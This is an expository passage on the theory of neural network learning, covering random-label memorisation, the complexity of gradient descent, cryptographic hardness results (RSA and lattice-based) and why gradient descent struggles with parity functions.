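Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training also finds such fits. They took two standard sets of labeled photographs, CIFAR10 (50,000 training images in 10 classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes), and replaced every training label with a random one. They then trained standard image networks with SGD and left the training settings unchanged. The following results are from runs without any of the usual measures against overfitting:

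| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Test accuracy on random labels was no better than guessing, because there was nothing to learn. Surprisingly, the networks still fit the random labels in training, which took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. They could also fit images made of random noise. One exception was AlexNet, an older design, which failed to converge on random labels when training included a penalty on large weights.

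The small Inception network had 1,649,402 weights, roughly sixteen times the 102,000 or so that the 2n + d construction would need to fit the same images. Random labels contain no pattern to make the search easier, so the ease of fitting must come mostly from the extra weights. The experiment is consistent with the hardness theorems, because their instances have carefully placed examples and few hidden nodes.

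A partial mathematical explanation starts with a network whose hidden nodes keep their random starting weights while only the output weights change. With squared error, the loss is then a bowl-shaped function of the output weights, with no separate valleys where gradient descent could get stuck. If there are at least as many hidden nodes as examples, and their outputs on the examples are linearly independent, the minimum loss is zero. In a very wide network, each hidden weight moves so little during training that much the same argument holds when the hidden weights change too. Simon Du and colleagues turned this into a convergence theorem for two-layer ReLU networks in 2018. Their theorem requires a width that grows as n⁶, where n is the number of examples. For CIFAR10 that would mean about 10²⁸ hidden nodes, even ignoring the theorem's other factors. The networks that Zhang and colleagues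 trained were smaller by more than twenty orders of magnitude, so a theorem of this kind shows how width can help but doesn't explain the success of ordinary networks.

### How hard gradient descent's own problem is

Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step until further steps make almost no difference, rather than searching directly for the best weights. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) asked how hard it is to find such a stopping point by any method. The input is a function f on a bounded region, together with its gradient, a step size and a precision ε. The goal is to find a point from which the next step lowers f by less than ε.

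A stopping point always exists, because f has a lowest point somewhere in the region. Checking a proposed stopping point takes a single step of gradient descent, so the only difficulty is finding one. Problems like this cannot be NP-hard unless NP is closed under swapping "yes" and "no" answers, which most researchers doubt, so complexity theorists compare them with other problems whose solutions are guaranteed to exist.

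Two classes of such problems matter here, PLS and PPAD. PLS covers local search, which keeps improving a candidate until no allowed change helps. PPAD covers problems equivalent to following arrows through a graph too large to write out. Given the start of one path, the task is to find the end of a path or another start. Fearnley and colleagues proved that finding a stopping point is complete for the intersection of the two classes, even when f has only two variables. A fast method for finding one would therefore solve every problem in the intersection quickly, and would also break some proposed cryptography.

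The result depends on the precision. On a cube with k variables, where L bounds how fast f and its gradient change, gradient descent with a suitable step size lowers f by at least ε²/(8L) at every step until it reaches a point where the slope is below ε or the boundary blocks further descent. Since f varies by at most 2√k·L over the cube, this takes at most 16√k·L²/ε² steps. With two variables and L = 1, a precision of 10⁻³ needs at most about 23 million steps, but for 10⁻³⁰ the bound is over 10⁶¹. The problem is hard because the precision can be exponentially fine. Writing down 10⁻³⁰ takes only about thirty digits, and a polynomial-time method must run in time polynomial in the number of digits. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Discover Limits of Major Research Algorithm* explains that doubling the precision may quadruple the running time, which is usually acceptable in machine learning.

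At moderate precision, gradient descent reliably reaches a nearly flat point, but that point may not fit the data. It may be a local minimum with a high loss, or a saddle, where the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Fearnley and colleagues cite proofs that no polynomial-time method can find even a local minimum in general unless P = NP, and that deciding whether a given point is a local minimum is already hard. Training large networks often ends near zero error, but this depends on the networks and their data. Gradient descent does not find some rules that a network can represent, such as parity.

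### Which fit does training return?

A large network can usually fit its training set with many different settings of its weights. Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on CIFAR10 with only a fraction of the labels randomised, and the networks fitted every mixture perfectly. A network trained on a mixture is right on all the images that kept their true labels and wrong on most of the others. So some weights fit tens of thousands of correct labels but misclassify thousands of similar images, and gradient descent finds them when the training data includes the wrong labels. When all the labels are true, the same procedure finds weights that classify 86% of new images correctly. The bound for finite classes can't explain this, because it needs a class too small to fit arbitrary labels.

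Part of the explanation must lie in the inductive bias of the training method, which Zhang and colleagues identified for linear models. If a linear model has more weights than examples and its weights start at zero, SGD converges to the exact fit with the smallest weights, measured by the sum of their squares. But smaller weights do not reliably mean better predictions. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an exact linear fit in a suitable feature space had a weight norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. Preprocessing the images raised the norm to 390 and halved the error.

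Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, find the same weakness in more recent explanations. According to many of these, training prefers simple functions among those that fit perfectly, and simple functions generalise well. Classical theory connects simplicity with generalisation, but its theorems concern the simplicity of the hypothesis class, and the random-label experiment indicates that the class of networks that training can reach is not simple. The newer explanations rely instead on the simplicity of the individual function, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects this with accuracy on new data. Whether the preferred function generalises well then depends on an assumption about the task that the training data cannot confirm.

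## Decryption as a learning problem: functions no efficient learner can predict

A learner that cannot find a consistent three-term DNF can use a 3-CNF instead and predict just as well. For some other classes, no efficient learner can predict well using any hypothesis that is quick to run. Kearns and Valiant (1994) proved this in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* by showing that such a learner could decrypt messages assumed to be secure. Their result holds even for weak learning.

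### The last bit of an encrypted number

In public-key cryptography, Alice publishes a method for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret. Anyone can send her a message, but an eavesdropper, Eve, who sees only the encrypted version cannot recover the original in a reasonable time.

The RSA scheme does this with remainders. Alice chooses two large primes p and q. She publishes their product N and an encryption exponent e that shares no factor greater than 1 with (p − 1)(q − 1). A message is a whole number x from 0 to N − 1, and its encryption is y = xᵉ mod N, the remainder when xᵉ is divided by N. Alice decrypts with a secret exponent d, chosen so that ed leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). This choice ensures that yᵈ mod N equals x. Alice can compute d easily because she knows p and q. Eve knows only N and e, and nobody has found a fast way for an ordinary computer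 to decrypt with those alone.

In a small example, p = 3 and q = 11, so N = 33 and (p − 1)(q − 1) = 20. With e = 3, the decryption exponent is d = 7, because 3 × 7 = 21, which is one more than a multiple of 20. The number 5 encrypts to 26, since 5³ = 125 = 3 × 33 + 26. To decrypt 26, Alice squares it repeatedly to get 26² = 16 and 26⁴ = 25 (mod 33). Since 7 = 4 + 2 + 1, she then multiplies 25 × 16 × 26 = 10,400, which leaves remainder 5 when divided by 33.

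In the learning problem, the input is an encrypted number and the label is the last binary digit of the original, which is 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones:

| Original number (hidden from the learner) | Encrypted number (input) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 27 | 1 |
| 4 | 31 | 0 |
| 5 | 26 | 1 |
| 6 | 18 | 0 |
| 7 | 13 | 1 |
| 8 | 17 | 0 |

A learner could memorise all 33 pairs, but an N of 2,048 bits, a common size in practice, gives more than 10⁶¹⁶ of them.

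Eve can generate examples like these herself. She picks a number, notes its last bit and encrypts it, which requires only N and e. If an efficient algorithm could learn the rule from examples, she could run it on her own examples and use the resulting hypothesis on Alice's messages. Collecting more data made learning easy for the class that Blanc and colleagues built from satisfiability, but it cannot make this problem easy, because Eve already has an unlimited supply of examples.

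### From one bit to the whole message

A hypothesis that always predicts the last bit correctly would let Eve read the whole message. If she multiplies y by 2ᵉ, she gets the encryption of 2x mod N. When 2x is below N, 2x mod N is just 2x, which is even. Otherwise it is 2x − N, which is odd because N is odd. The predicted bit therefore shows whether x lies in the lower or upper half of the range, and each further multiplication halves the range again.

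Eve starts from 26 and repeatedly multiplies by 2³ = 8 (mod 33), which gives 10, 14, 13, 5 and 7. The hypothesis labels them 0, 0, 1, 0 and 0. The first two labels put x below 8.25, the third puts it above 4.125, and the last two lower the upper limit to 5.16, which leaves 5 as the only possible whole number.

A learned hypothesis would make mistakes, and this simple procedure fails when predictions are wrong. Kearns and Valiant therefore rely on a stronger theorem by Alexi and colleagues, which shows how to recover the whole message efficiently from a predictor that is right with probability only 1/2 + 1/p(l), where l is the length of N and p is any fixed polynomial. So if RSA is secure, no efficient learner can predict noticeably better than random guessing.

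Eve has enough information to decrypt RSA messages, because N and e determine a working d before she has seen any examples. Only the computation needed to find this short rule protects the messages. Even if she considered every exponent below a 2,048-bit N, she would have at most 2²⁰⁴⁸ hypotheses. By the bound for finite classes, 14,226 examples would be enough for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and she could quickly test a proposed exponent on them. Kearns and Valiant contrast this with the *one-time pad*, in which Alice and Bob share a long table of random bits and use each bit once. No short rule connects those messages, so Eve could not decode them even with unlimited time.

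An overparameterised network could memorise all 14,226 labels, as Zhang and colleagues' networks memorised random labels. But unless training had broken RSA, the network would be right on only about half of new inputs.

### Small circuits that decrypt

To prove that a class is hard to learn, we must be able to write the decryption rule as a member of the class. Repeated squaring makes this awkward because each step depends on the one before. Kearns and Valiant avoid the problem by including the list y, y², y⁴, y⁸ and so on (mod N) in every input. Eve can compute this list from y, so it doesn't help her learn the rule. With the list supplied, decryption only requires multiplying the right entries together (mod N), which for d = 7 are y, y² and y⁴.

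*The Computational Complexity of Machine Learning* (Kearns, 1990) shows that an efficient learner for Boolean formulas would break RSA. A circuit with d built into its wiring can do the remaining multiplication in a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of the input length, and such a circuit can be rewritten as a Boolean formula of polynomial size. An efficient learner for finite automata, which read a string one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed set of states they are in, would also break RSA. So would an efficient learner for threshold circuits with a constant number of layers, which are a simple kind of neural network. Any class that contains one of these three is at least as hard to learn. An efficient learner for any of them could also be used to factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4) and to recognise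 which numbers are squares modulo N. Researchers believe that both tasks are hard.

Letting the learner choose inputs and ask for their labels does not generally remove the hardness. It would help with plain RSA, since Eve's halving procedure needs only the last bits of a few chosen numbers. But some encryption schemes are designed to withstand this attack. In *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, Dana Angluin and Michael Kharitonov used such schemes to show that formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits remain hard to learn.

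The hardness doesn't depend on the peculiar format of the inputs in the RSA problem either. Servedio describes an older argument, noted by Valiant in 1984, that uses *pseudorandom functions*. Each function has a short secret key and a small circuit, yet no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from those of a truly random function. A successful learner could distinguish them, because it could predict the pseudorandom function but not the random one. This argument works even when the inputs are uniformly random and the learner can also choose inputs of its own. Naor and Reingold later showed that five layers of majority gates can compute pseudorandom functions if factoring Blum integers is hard.

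### Halfspaces and shallow networks

Lattice-based codes extend the hardness to simpler classes of functions. A *lattice* is the set of all whole-number combinations of some basis vectors, such as the corners of the squares on graph paper. Finding its shortest non-zero vector is easy in two dimensions, but every known algorithm takes time exponential in the dimension n, even to get within the approximation factors that these codes rely on. Klivans and Sherstov (2009), in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, used Oded Regev's lattice-based codes to prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the AND of n^ε halfspaces, for any constant ε > 0, if certain shortest-vector problems are hard to approximate. Networks with two layers of majority gates are also hard to learn under the same kind of assumption.

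*Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) constructs a set of points that looks like an ordinary bell curve in almost every direction, but along one secret direction the points lie in thin layers with alternating labels. Anyone who knows that direction can read off a point's label from its position along it, but an efficient learner that doesn't know the direction cannot tell the labels from coin flips. If t is a point's position along the secret direction, the condition (t − a)(t − b) > 0 excludes a negative layer between positions a and b, so k such conditions can exclude k negative layers. Each condition is quadratic, but it becomes a halfspace if the input includes the products of every pair of coordinates.

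Other researchers reduced the number of halfspaces by changing the assumption. Servedio reports that Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz (2016) assumed that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell satisfiable formulas from random ones with so many constraints that they are almost certainly unsatisfiable. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, assumed that *local pseudorandom generators* exist. These stretch a short random seed into a much longer string that no efficient algorithm can tell from random, although each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. Each output bit supplies one example, whose input lists which seed bits the output bit depends on and whose label is the output bit's value. The seed determines a simple rule that predicts every label, but a learner that found such a rule would show that the string was not random.

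| Result | Number of halfspaces in n dimensions | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Klivans and Sherstov | n^ε, for any constant ε > 0 | no polynomial-time algorithm for certain lattice problems |
| Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz | anything growing faster than log n | random constraint formulas are hard to refute |
| Daniely and Vardi | anything that grows with n | local pseudorandom generators exist |
| Tiegel | anything growing faster than log log n | lattice problems take exponential time, even for quantum computers |

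For n = 1,000,000, the square root of n is 1,000, log₂ n is about 20 and log₂ log₂ n is about 4.3. The theorems describe growth, so they don't set a threshold at any particular n. Tiegel regards the lattice assumption as better established than the assumption about local generators, though it is a stronger assumption than Klivans and Sherstov needed. For two halfspaces and arbitrary input distributions, nobody has found an efficient algorithm or any real evidence that none exists.

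These assumptions can turn out to be false. Servedio recounts that a 2014 paper by Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived several strong hardness results from a new assumption about random constraint problems, and that Allen and colleagues soon refuted the assumption with an efficient algorithm. Later work recovered many of the results from other assumptions. RSA is also vulnerable, since a large enough quantum computer could factor N quickly. Results based on lattices are not known to share this weakness.

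Shallow networks are also hard to learn, because a small one can compute an AND of halfspaces. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014) points out that the hardness remains even if the learner may answer with a much larger network or a mixture of several. The theorems about halfspaces let an adversary choose the input distribution, but Daniely and Vardi showed that networks with two hidden layers are hard to learn even on Gaussian inputs, where each coordinate is drawn independently from a bell curve. Li, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved the same for a single hidden layer of ReLU nodes, assuming that the shortest-vector problem is hard to approximate in the worst case. Even a single node is hard to learn if its output oscillates like a cosine and the labels are slightly noisy, according to *On the Cryptographic Hardness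 of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021). This result covers every polynomial-time algorithm, whereas earlier theorems about such nodes covered only restricted methods such as gradient descent.

Two further results test whether real problems might be easier for other reasons. Many researchers think that natural data, such as photographs, lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) shows that one-hidden-layer networks remain hard to learn on some surfaces of this kind, so this structure alone is not enough to make learning easy. The hard networks might also have finely tuned weights, so that a small random change to the weights would make them learnable. *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (2023) notes that earlier theorems for specific distributions did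 not cover such changes, and proves that some networks are still hard to learn after them.

### Do natural tasks resemble codes?

The RSA assumption is about randomly chosen keys and messages, so it implies that an efficient learner fails on typical ones. An NP-hardness theorem alone leaves open the possibility that hard instances almost never arise. For lattice problems, Klivans and Sherstov note a stronger guarantee: an algorithm that solved even a small but non-negligible fraction of instances could be turned into one that solved them all. This is not known for factoring.

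But "typical" here means typical of functions that cryptographers designed to be unpredictable. *From Approximation to Emergence* concludes that these classes can encode hard prediction problems when nothing is assumed about the data, but that this does not make practical networks unlearnable. In a good code, a partly correct answer is useless. If Eve tried the exponent 6 instead of 7, she would decrypt 26 to 4 and 31 to 31, and get both labels wrong. In many ordinary tasks, a partly correct rule still helps. Someone who identifies dogs by their fur and four legs will make mistakes, but will do much better than chance and can improve from there. Servedio motivates PAC learning with a child who learns to recognise dogs from a picture book, and takes it as clear from experience that such efficient learning happens. The image networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on true labels provide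 similar evidence, since they would have done no better than guessing on new photographs if the labels had followed a well-encrypted rule.

Developers can also detect this sort of failure easily, because a few hundred fresh examples are enough to show that a hypothesis is right only half the time. In the choice between x₂ and x₂ ∧ x₅, by contrast, the unintended rule fitted all the data. Cryptographic hardness therefore gives a reason to expect that training will sometimes produce no good predictor, but much less reason to expect a good predictor with the wrong aims.

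Nobody has proved whether human preferences resemble decryption functions. People often predict what others want far better than chance, which suggests much of the pattern is learnable. But they may owe some of this ability to a shared biology and upbringing, and a machine that sees only their choices would lack that advantage, as Eve lacks Alice's key. Preferences could also be easy to predict in most situations and very hard in a few. If one yes-or-no question in a thousand were hard, a model that could only guess on the hard ones but answered the rest correctly would still pass 300 random tests without an error about 86% of the time.

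## Parity: a function gradient descent cannot find and linear algebra can

The standard example of a function that gradient descent fails to learn, but other methods learn easily, is the *parity* of a hidden subset of bits. Linear algebra recovers the subset from slightly more examples than there are bits. A small network can compute the function, but training one by gradient descent fails once the subset is moderately large. This failure does not rest on an unproven assumption, as the hardness of decryption does, but it applies only to a restricted kind of algorithm.

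The inputs are strings of n random bits. A secret subset S of the n positions determines the label, which is 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s in those positions and 0 otherwise. For example, if S = {1, 2, 4}, the input 0110 has one 1 in those positions, so its label is 1. The input 1100 has two, so its label is 0.

### Solving for the hidden subset

Let sᵢ be 1 if position i is in S and 0 if it is not. The label of x is then s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ modulo 2, so every example gives a linear equation in the unknowns. With four bits and the same S, four examples are enough:

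| Example | Label | Equation (modulo 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ = 0 |
| 0110 | 1 | s₂ + s₃ = 1 |
| 1011 | 0 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 0101 | 0 | s₂ + s₄ = 0 |

Modulo 2, any unknown added to itself gives 0, so adding the first equation to the third removes s₁ and leaves s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0. Adding the second equation to that leaves s₄ = 1. The fourth equation then gives s₂ = 1, the second gives s₃ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. Therefore S is {1, 2, 4}.

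This method, Gaussian elimination, takes about n³ steps. With n + 20 random examples, the chance that a second subset also fits them is below one in a million. For n = 100, that means 120 examples and about a million steps. If no parity fits the examples, the elimination ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Checking a proposed subset takes only 20 random examples. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong subset passes all 20 tests less than once in a million tries.

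Once the subset S is known, it is easy to write down a network that computes its parity. Suppose S contains three bits, and let t be the number of them that equal 1. The sum max(t, 0) − 2·max(t − 1, 0) + 2·max(t − 2, 0) equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for t = 0, 1, 2 and 3, which is the parity. A network with three ReLU nodes can compute this sum if each node gives weight 1 to the bits in S and weight 0 to the rest. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, state that a network with |S| + 1 hidden nodes and weights of moderate size can compute the parity of any subset S exactly.

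### How little the gradient depends on the subset

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with 10n hidden ReLU nodes on randomly chosen parities of n bits. Networks of this width can represent every such parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the networks did no better than guessing after any reasonable training time. Gaussian elimination would need about 27,000 steps for a problem of that size.

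Their explanation is that the gradient hardly depends on which subset is the right one. The proof is simpler if we write each bit as +1 or −1 instead of 0 or 1. The parity of a subset S is then the product of its bits, χ_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} xᵢ. If we multiply the parities of two different subsets, every bit they share appears twice and cancels, since xᵢ² = 1. At least one bit remains, and the product of the remaining bits is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it averages 0 over all inputs. Different parities are therefore uncorrelated, even if their subsets differ in a single position, so a learner with 49 of 50 positions right agrees with the labels no more often than one that guesses at random.

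Now take any network with weights w and output p(x), and let g(x) be the vector of derivatives of p(x) with respect to the weights. With squared error, the gradient of the average loss is

∇F_S(w) = E[p(x)g(x)] − E[χ_S(x)g(x)],

where E is the average over all inputs. Only the second term depends on S, and its component for weight j is the correlation between χ_S and gⱼ. The 2ⁿ parities behave like perpendicular axes of length 1. As in Pythagoras' theorem, the squared correlations of gⱼ with all of them add up to the average of gⱼ². If S is random, the expected squared correlation with χ_S is therefore only 1/2ⁿ of that average. Summing over the weights gives

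Var(∇F_S(w)) ≤ G²/2ⁿ,

where the variance is over the choice of S and G² is the average squared length of g(x).

For n = 100 and G = 1, the gradients for different subsets typically differ from their common mean by at most 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. Rounding a number near 1 to 32-bit precision can cause an error about 70 million times as large. Estimating the gradient from b examples also adds an error of roughly 1/√b, so a batch would need about 10³⁰ examples to bring this error down to 2⁻⁵⁰. A deeper or wider network can change the bound only through G, which would have to be astronomically large to matter.

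*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies the parity of all n bits in a model that combines its inputs in pairs along a tree. Its theorem rules out spurious local minima of minimum norm, so a path to lower loss exists, and the obstacle is not that training gets stuck in a bad local minimum. But from one partly trained point, every such path has order at least n/2, and the low-order derivatives that training relies on do not reveal any of them.

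The variance bound alone doesn't prove that training must fail. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) points out that the right algorithm can reconstruct the parity from the gradients on a list of random inputs. A proof of failure therefore also has to assume that the learner receives the gradient with limited precision.

### Statistical queries and noisy labels

In the 1990s, Michael Kearns introduced a general model of learning from averages. In each round, the learner makes a *statistical query* by choosing a function Φ(x, y) of an input and its label, with values between −1 and 1. It receives the average of Φ over the distribution of examples, with an error of up to τ, and never sees individual examples. Each component of a gradient is an average of this kind, so gradient descent with limited precision is a statistical query algorithm.

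Suppose the reply to every query is the average Φ would have if the labels were coin flips. By the same Pythagorean argument, this reply is accurate to within τ for all but at most 1/τ² subsets. As *From Approximation to Emergence* explains, one query can therefore rule out only about 1/τ² of the 2ⁿ subsets. With n = 100, τ = 10⁻⁶ and a billion queries, a learner can rule out at most 10²¹ of about 1.3 × 10³⁰ subsets. A network with a billion weights makes a billion queries at every step, so even after a million steps it would have ruled out less than 0.1% of the subsets.

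In this proof, an adversary chooses the error in each reply. Shoshani and Shamir note that real gradient descent gets either the exact average or a randomly perturbed one, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki (2024) note that an earlier theorem about gradient methods also holds only for certain adversarial errors. They extend that theorem from averages over all inputs to averages over a finite training set, but still assume adversarial errors.

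Kearns designed statistical queries for building learners that tolerate wrong labels. If each label is wrong with probability 10%, every correlation with the labels shrinks by a fifth, and a learner that works with averages can allow for that. Gaussian elimination is much more fragile. In the four-bit example, changing the label of 0110 from 1 to 0 changes the solution to s₁ = s₂ = s₃ = s₄ = 0, the empty subset.

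With noisy labels, one can repeat the elimination on different examples until a run happens to use only correctly labeled ones, testing each answer on fresh data. For n = 100 and 10% noise, a set of 100 examples is entirely correct about once in 38,000 tries, which is feasible, but for n = 1,000 the rate falls to about once in 10⁴⁶. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a faster method, but its running time still grows as 2 to a power of order n/log n. Several encryption schemes rely on the assumption that noisy parities are hard to learn.

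### When SGD can imitate any learner

The impossibility result does not hold without restrictions on precision and batch size. In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) constructed a network that SGD can train to learn anything an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. SGD must use one example per step, and the starting weights are not random but set so that the network acts as a general-purpose computer, running the other algorithm as it trains. The construction does not depend on the hidden subset and still works when the gradients have small random errors. Abbe and Sandon also proved that noisy gradient descent with fully averaged gradients cannot learn parities in a polynomial number of steps, whatever the starting weights.

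The two results are compatible because the gradient on one example is not averaged with others, so it can carry that example's bits and label into the weights, where the rest of the network can process them. In a batch of b examples, each one still changes the average by about 1/b, which sufficiently precise arithmetic can detect. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) states the condition in terms of b and the gradient's rounding error, ρ. SGD can imitate any learner when b is below 1/(8ρ), but can do no more than statistical queries when b grows faster than log(n)/ρ². For ρ = 2⁻¹⁰ and n = 100, the first threshold is 128 examples and the second expression is about 5 million. The paper leaves open what happens between the two.

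Ordinary training often uses batches small enough for the first condition, but it starts from random weights, which do not contain a program for Gaussian elimination. Someone would have to write that program into the network, and could run it directly instead. Abbe and Sandon acknowledge that there may be no practical reason to use SGD in this way. But their construction shows that any proof that SGD fails to learn parity must assume something about the starting weights, the batch size or the noise.

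### A fixed subset and ordinary starting weights

The theorems so far are about a random or worst-case subset. In practice, standard networks also fail to learn particular parities known in advance, such as the parity of all n bits. No theorem can rule out every method for a fixed function, because an algorithm could simply output that function. Shoshani and Shamir therefore studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer and Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent that adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights at each step. They measured success by the correlation between the network's output and the parity, which is 1 for a perfect network and 0 for a network that always outputs 0.

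They proved that for any fixed subset S above a certain size, the correlation very probably stays below e^(−|S|/18) unless the number of steps or some other setting is exponentially large in |S|. The gradient for a hidden node depends on how well the parity correlates with the halfspace on which the node is active. For a halfspace in a random direction, the average squared correlation is below 6e^(−|S|/4), so with 100 bits in S, the typical correlation is at most about 10⁻⁵. Some directions give a much stronger signal, including the one with equal weights on exactly the bits in S, but random starting weights almost never point that way, so the weights wander almost as if there were no gradient.

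The constants in this theorem are too large to explain the failures at 30 bits. For a network with 1,000 hidden nodes, 2,000 inputs, a noise level of 0.01 and a million steps, the theorem applies only when S has at least about 1,500 bits. It also assumes an unusual loss function, the correlation itself, because the proof requires the weights to stay equally likely to point in every direction.

Whether gradient descent makes progress on parities can depend on the network it starts from. Shoshani and Shamir mention a result by Abbe and Boix-Adserà in which bump-shaped activations and whole-number starting weights let noisy gradient descent reach a small but noticeable correlation with parities. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022) give a general condition in *An Initial Alignment between Neural Network and Target is Needed*. They define *initial alignment* as a measure of how strongly a randomly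 initialised network correlates with the target before training. If the alignment is negligible, noisy gradient descent from independent random weights cannot learn the target in polynomial time, so the network's designer must build in some knowledge of the target.

### Parities of a few bits

If S has only k bits, there are fewer candidates. A set of 100 bits has 161,700 subsets of size three, but about 1.7 × 10¹³ of size ten. About k log n examples contain enough information to identify the subset, yet a statistical query algorithm with a constant error tolerance needs on the order of nᵏ queries.

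In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues found that ordinary SGD comes close to this limit on small problems. They tested inputs of n = 10, 20 and 30 bits, of which k = 2, 3 or 4 were relevant, using fifteen network configurations, three kinds of starting weights, three loss functions and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at some learning rate. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, although the exponent was higher on larger problems.

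Accuracy in these runs usually stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose suddenly. Two results suggest that the rise didn't come from a random search hitting the answer. Random search would sometimes succeed early, but in a million trials Barak and colleagues never saw a run finish far ahead of the rest. The time to success also depended mostly on the starting weights and much less on which random batches followed.

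A single ReLU node whose weights all start at 1 illustrates what happens instead. The node is active when most of its inputs are +1. The gradient for a relevant bit is the correlation between this majority function and the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. For an irrelevant bit, it is the correlation with a parity of k + 1 bits, which is weaker. With five inputs and two relevant bits, the gradient has size 3/16 for each relevant bit and 1/16 for each irrelevant bit. A single exact gradient therefore identifies the subset, and repeated small steps can amplify the difference long before accuracy improves.

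Barak and colleagues call this difference a *Fourier gap*. The gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), so detecting it takes about n^(k−1) examples. For n = 100, that is about 10,000 examples with three relevant bits and 10¹⁸ with ten. Their full proof covers only special starting weights and very large batches. Their experiments also succeeded with one example at a time.

Some networks trained on a fixed set of examples instead of fresh ones fitted the whole training set long before they did well on new inputs. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*. During the delay, the network is a consistent hypothesis but not the parity. Both have zero training error, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

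Learning sparse parities also requires the hidden weights to change. When they barely move, as in the very wide networks covered by the theorem of Simon Du and colleagues, the network acts like a linear model on fixed features. Its size must then grow as n raised to a power proportional to k to represent every k-bit parity. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, a 2026 paper on how a network's features develop in training, notes that researchers have therefore used parities to separate feature learning from fixed-feature methods.

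Parity is also hard partly because the inputs are uniformly distributed. *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026) reports experiments with the parity of three underlying variables, which were available to the network only through clusters of related inputs. Networks with 1,000 hidden nodes learned this parity to within 5% error, including in runs with 300 inputs. If the inputs were independent random bits, the parity would be uncorrelated with every smaller set of relevant bits, so a partly correct set would be indistinguishable from a wrong one.

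### Learning in small steps

Some functions of many bits are easy for gradient descent because it can learn them one part at a time. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, compare x₁x₂x₃x₄, the parity of four bits in ±1 form, with the "staircase" x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, whose label is a number rather than a single bit. In the staircase, a network can detect x₁ immediately. Learning x₁ strengthens the signal from x₁x₂ enough to reveal x₂, and so on. The four-bit parity has no smaller term to learn first, so the network must find all four positions together.

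Their measure of this difference is the *leap*. Write the target as a sum of products and put the products in whatever order makes the largest jump as small as possible, where a jump is the number of new variables that a product introduces. The size of the largest jump is the leap. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇, the jumps are 1, 2 and 4, so the leap is 4. If L is the leap, they conjecture that SGD with a fresh example at each step needs about n^(L−1) steps, or about n if L = 1. For n = 100, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this gives:

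| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 1 | 100 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 10⁶ |
| x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ | 10 | 10¹⁸ |
| x₁x₂⋯x₅ + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀ | 5 | 10⁸ |

The last two rows show the effect of a single intermediate product. The target in the last row still includes the ten-bit parity, but it also includes a five-bit product that the network can learn first. In an experiment with 100 inputs and products of 1, 5, 9 and 14 variables, the loss stayed flat and then dropped as the network learned each product in turn.

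The conjecture assumes a constant number of relevant variables and excludes some exceptional choices of coefficients. The proof covers two-layer networks trained with a modified form of SGD on a class of functions of Gaussian inputs. The conjecture also concerns training on fresh examples, and training repeatedly on the same data might require fewer examples.

### Supplying the intermediate steps

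Developers can also create the small steps by labelling intermediate results. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tried this with sets of k small images, each showing a line that sloped up or down. The target was the parity of the k slopes. Networks that also received the slope of each image as a label learned the task within 2,500 steps. Networks that received only the final parity performed worse even after 20,000 steps, and with larger k they made no visible progress.

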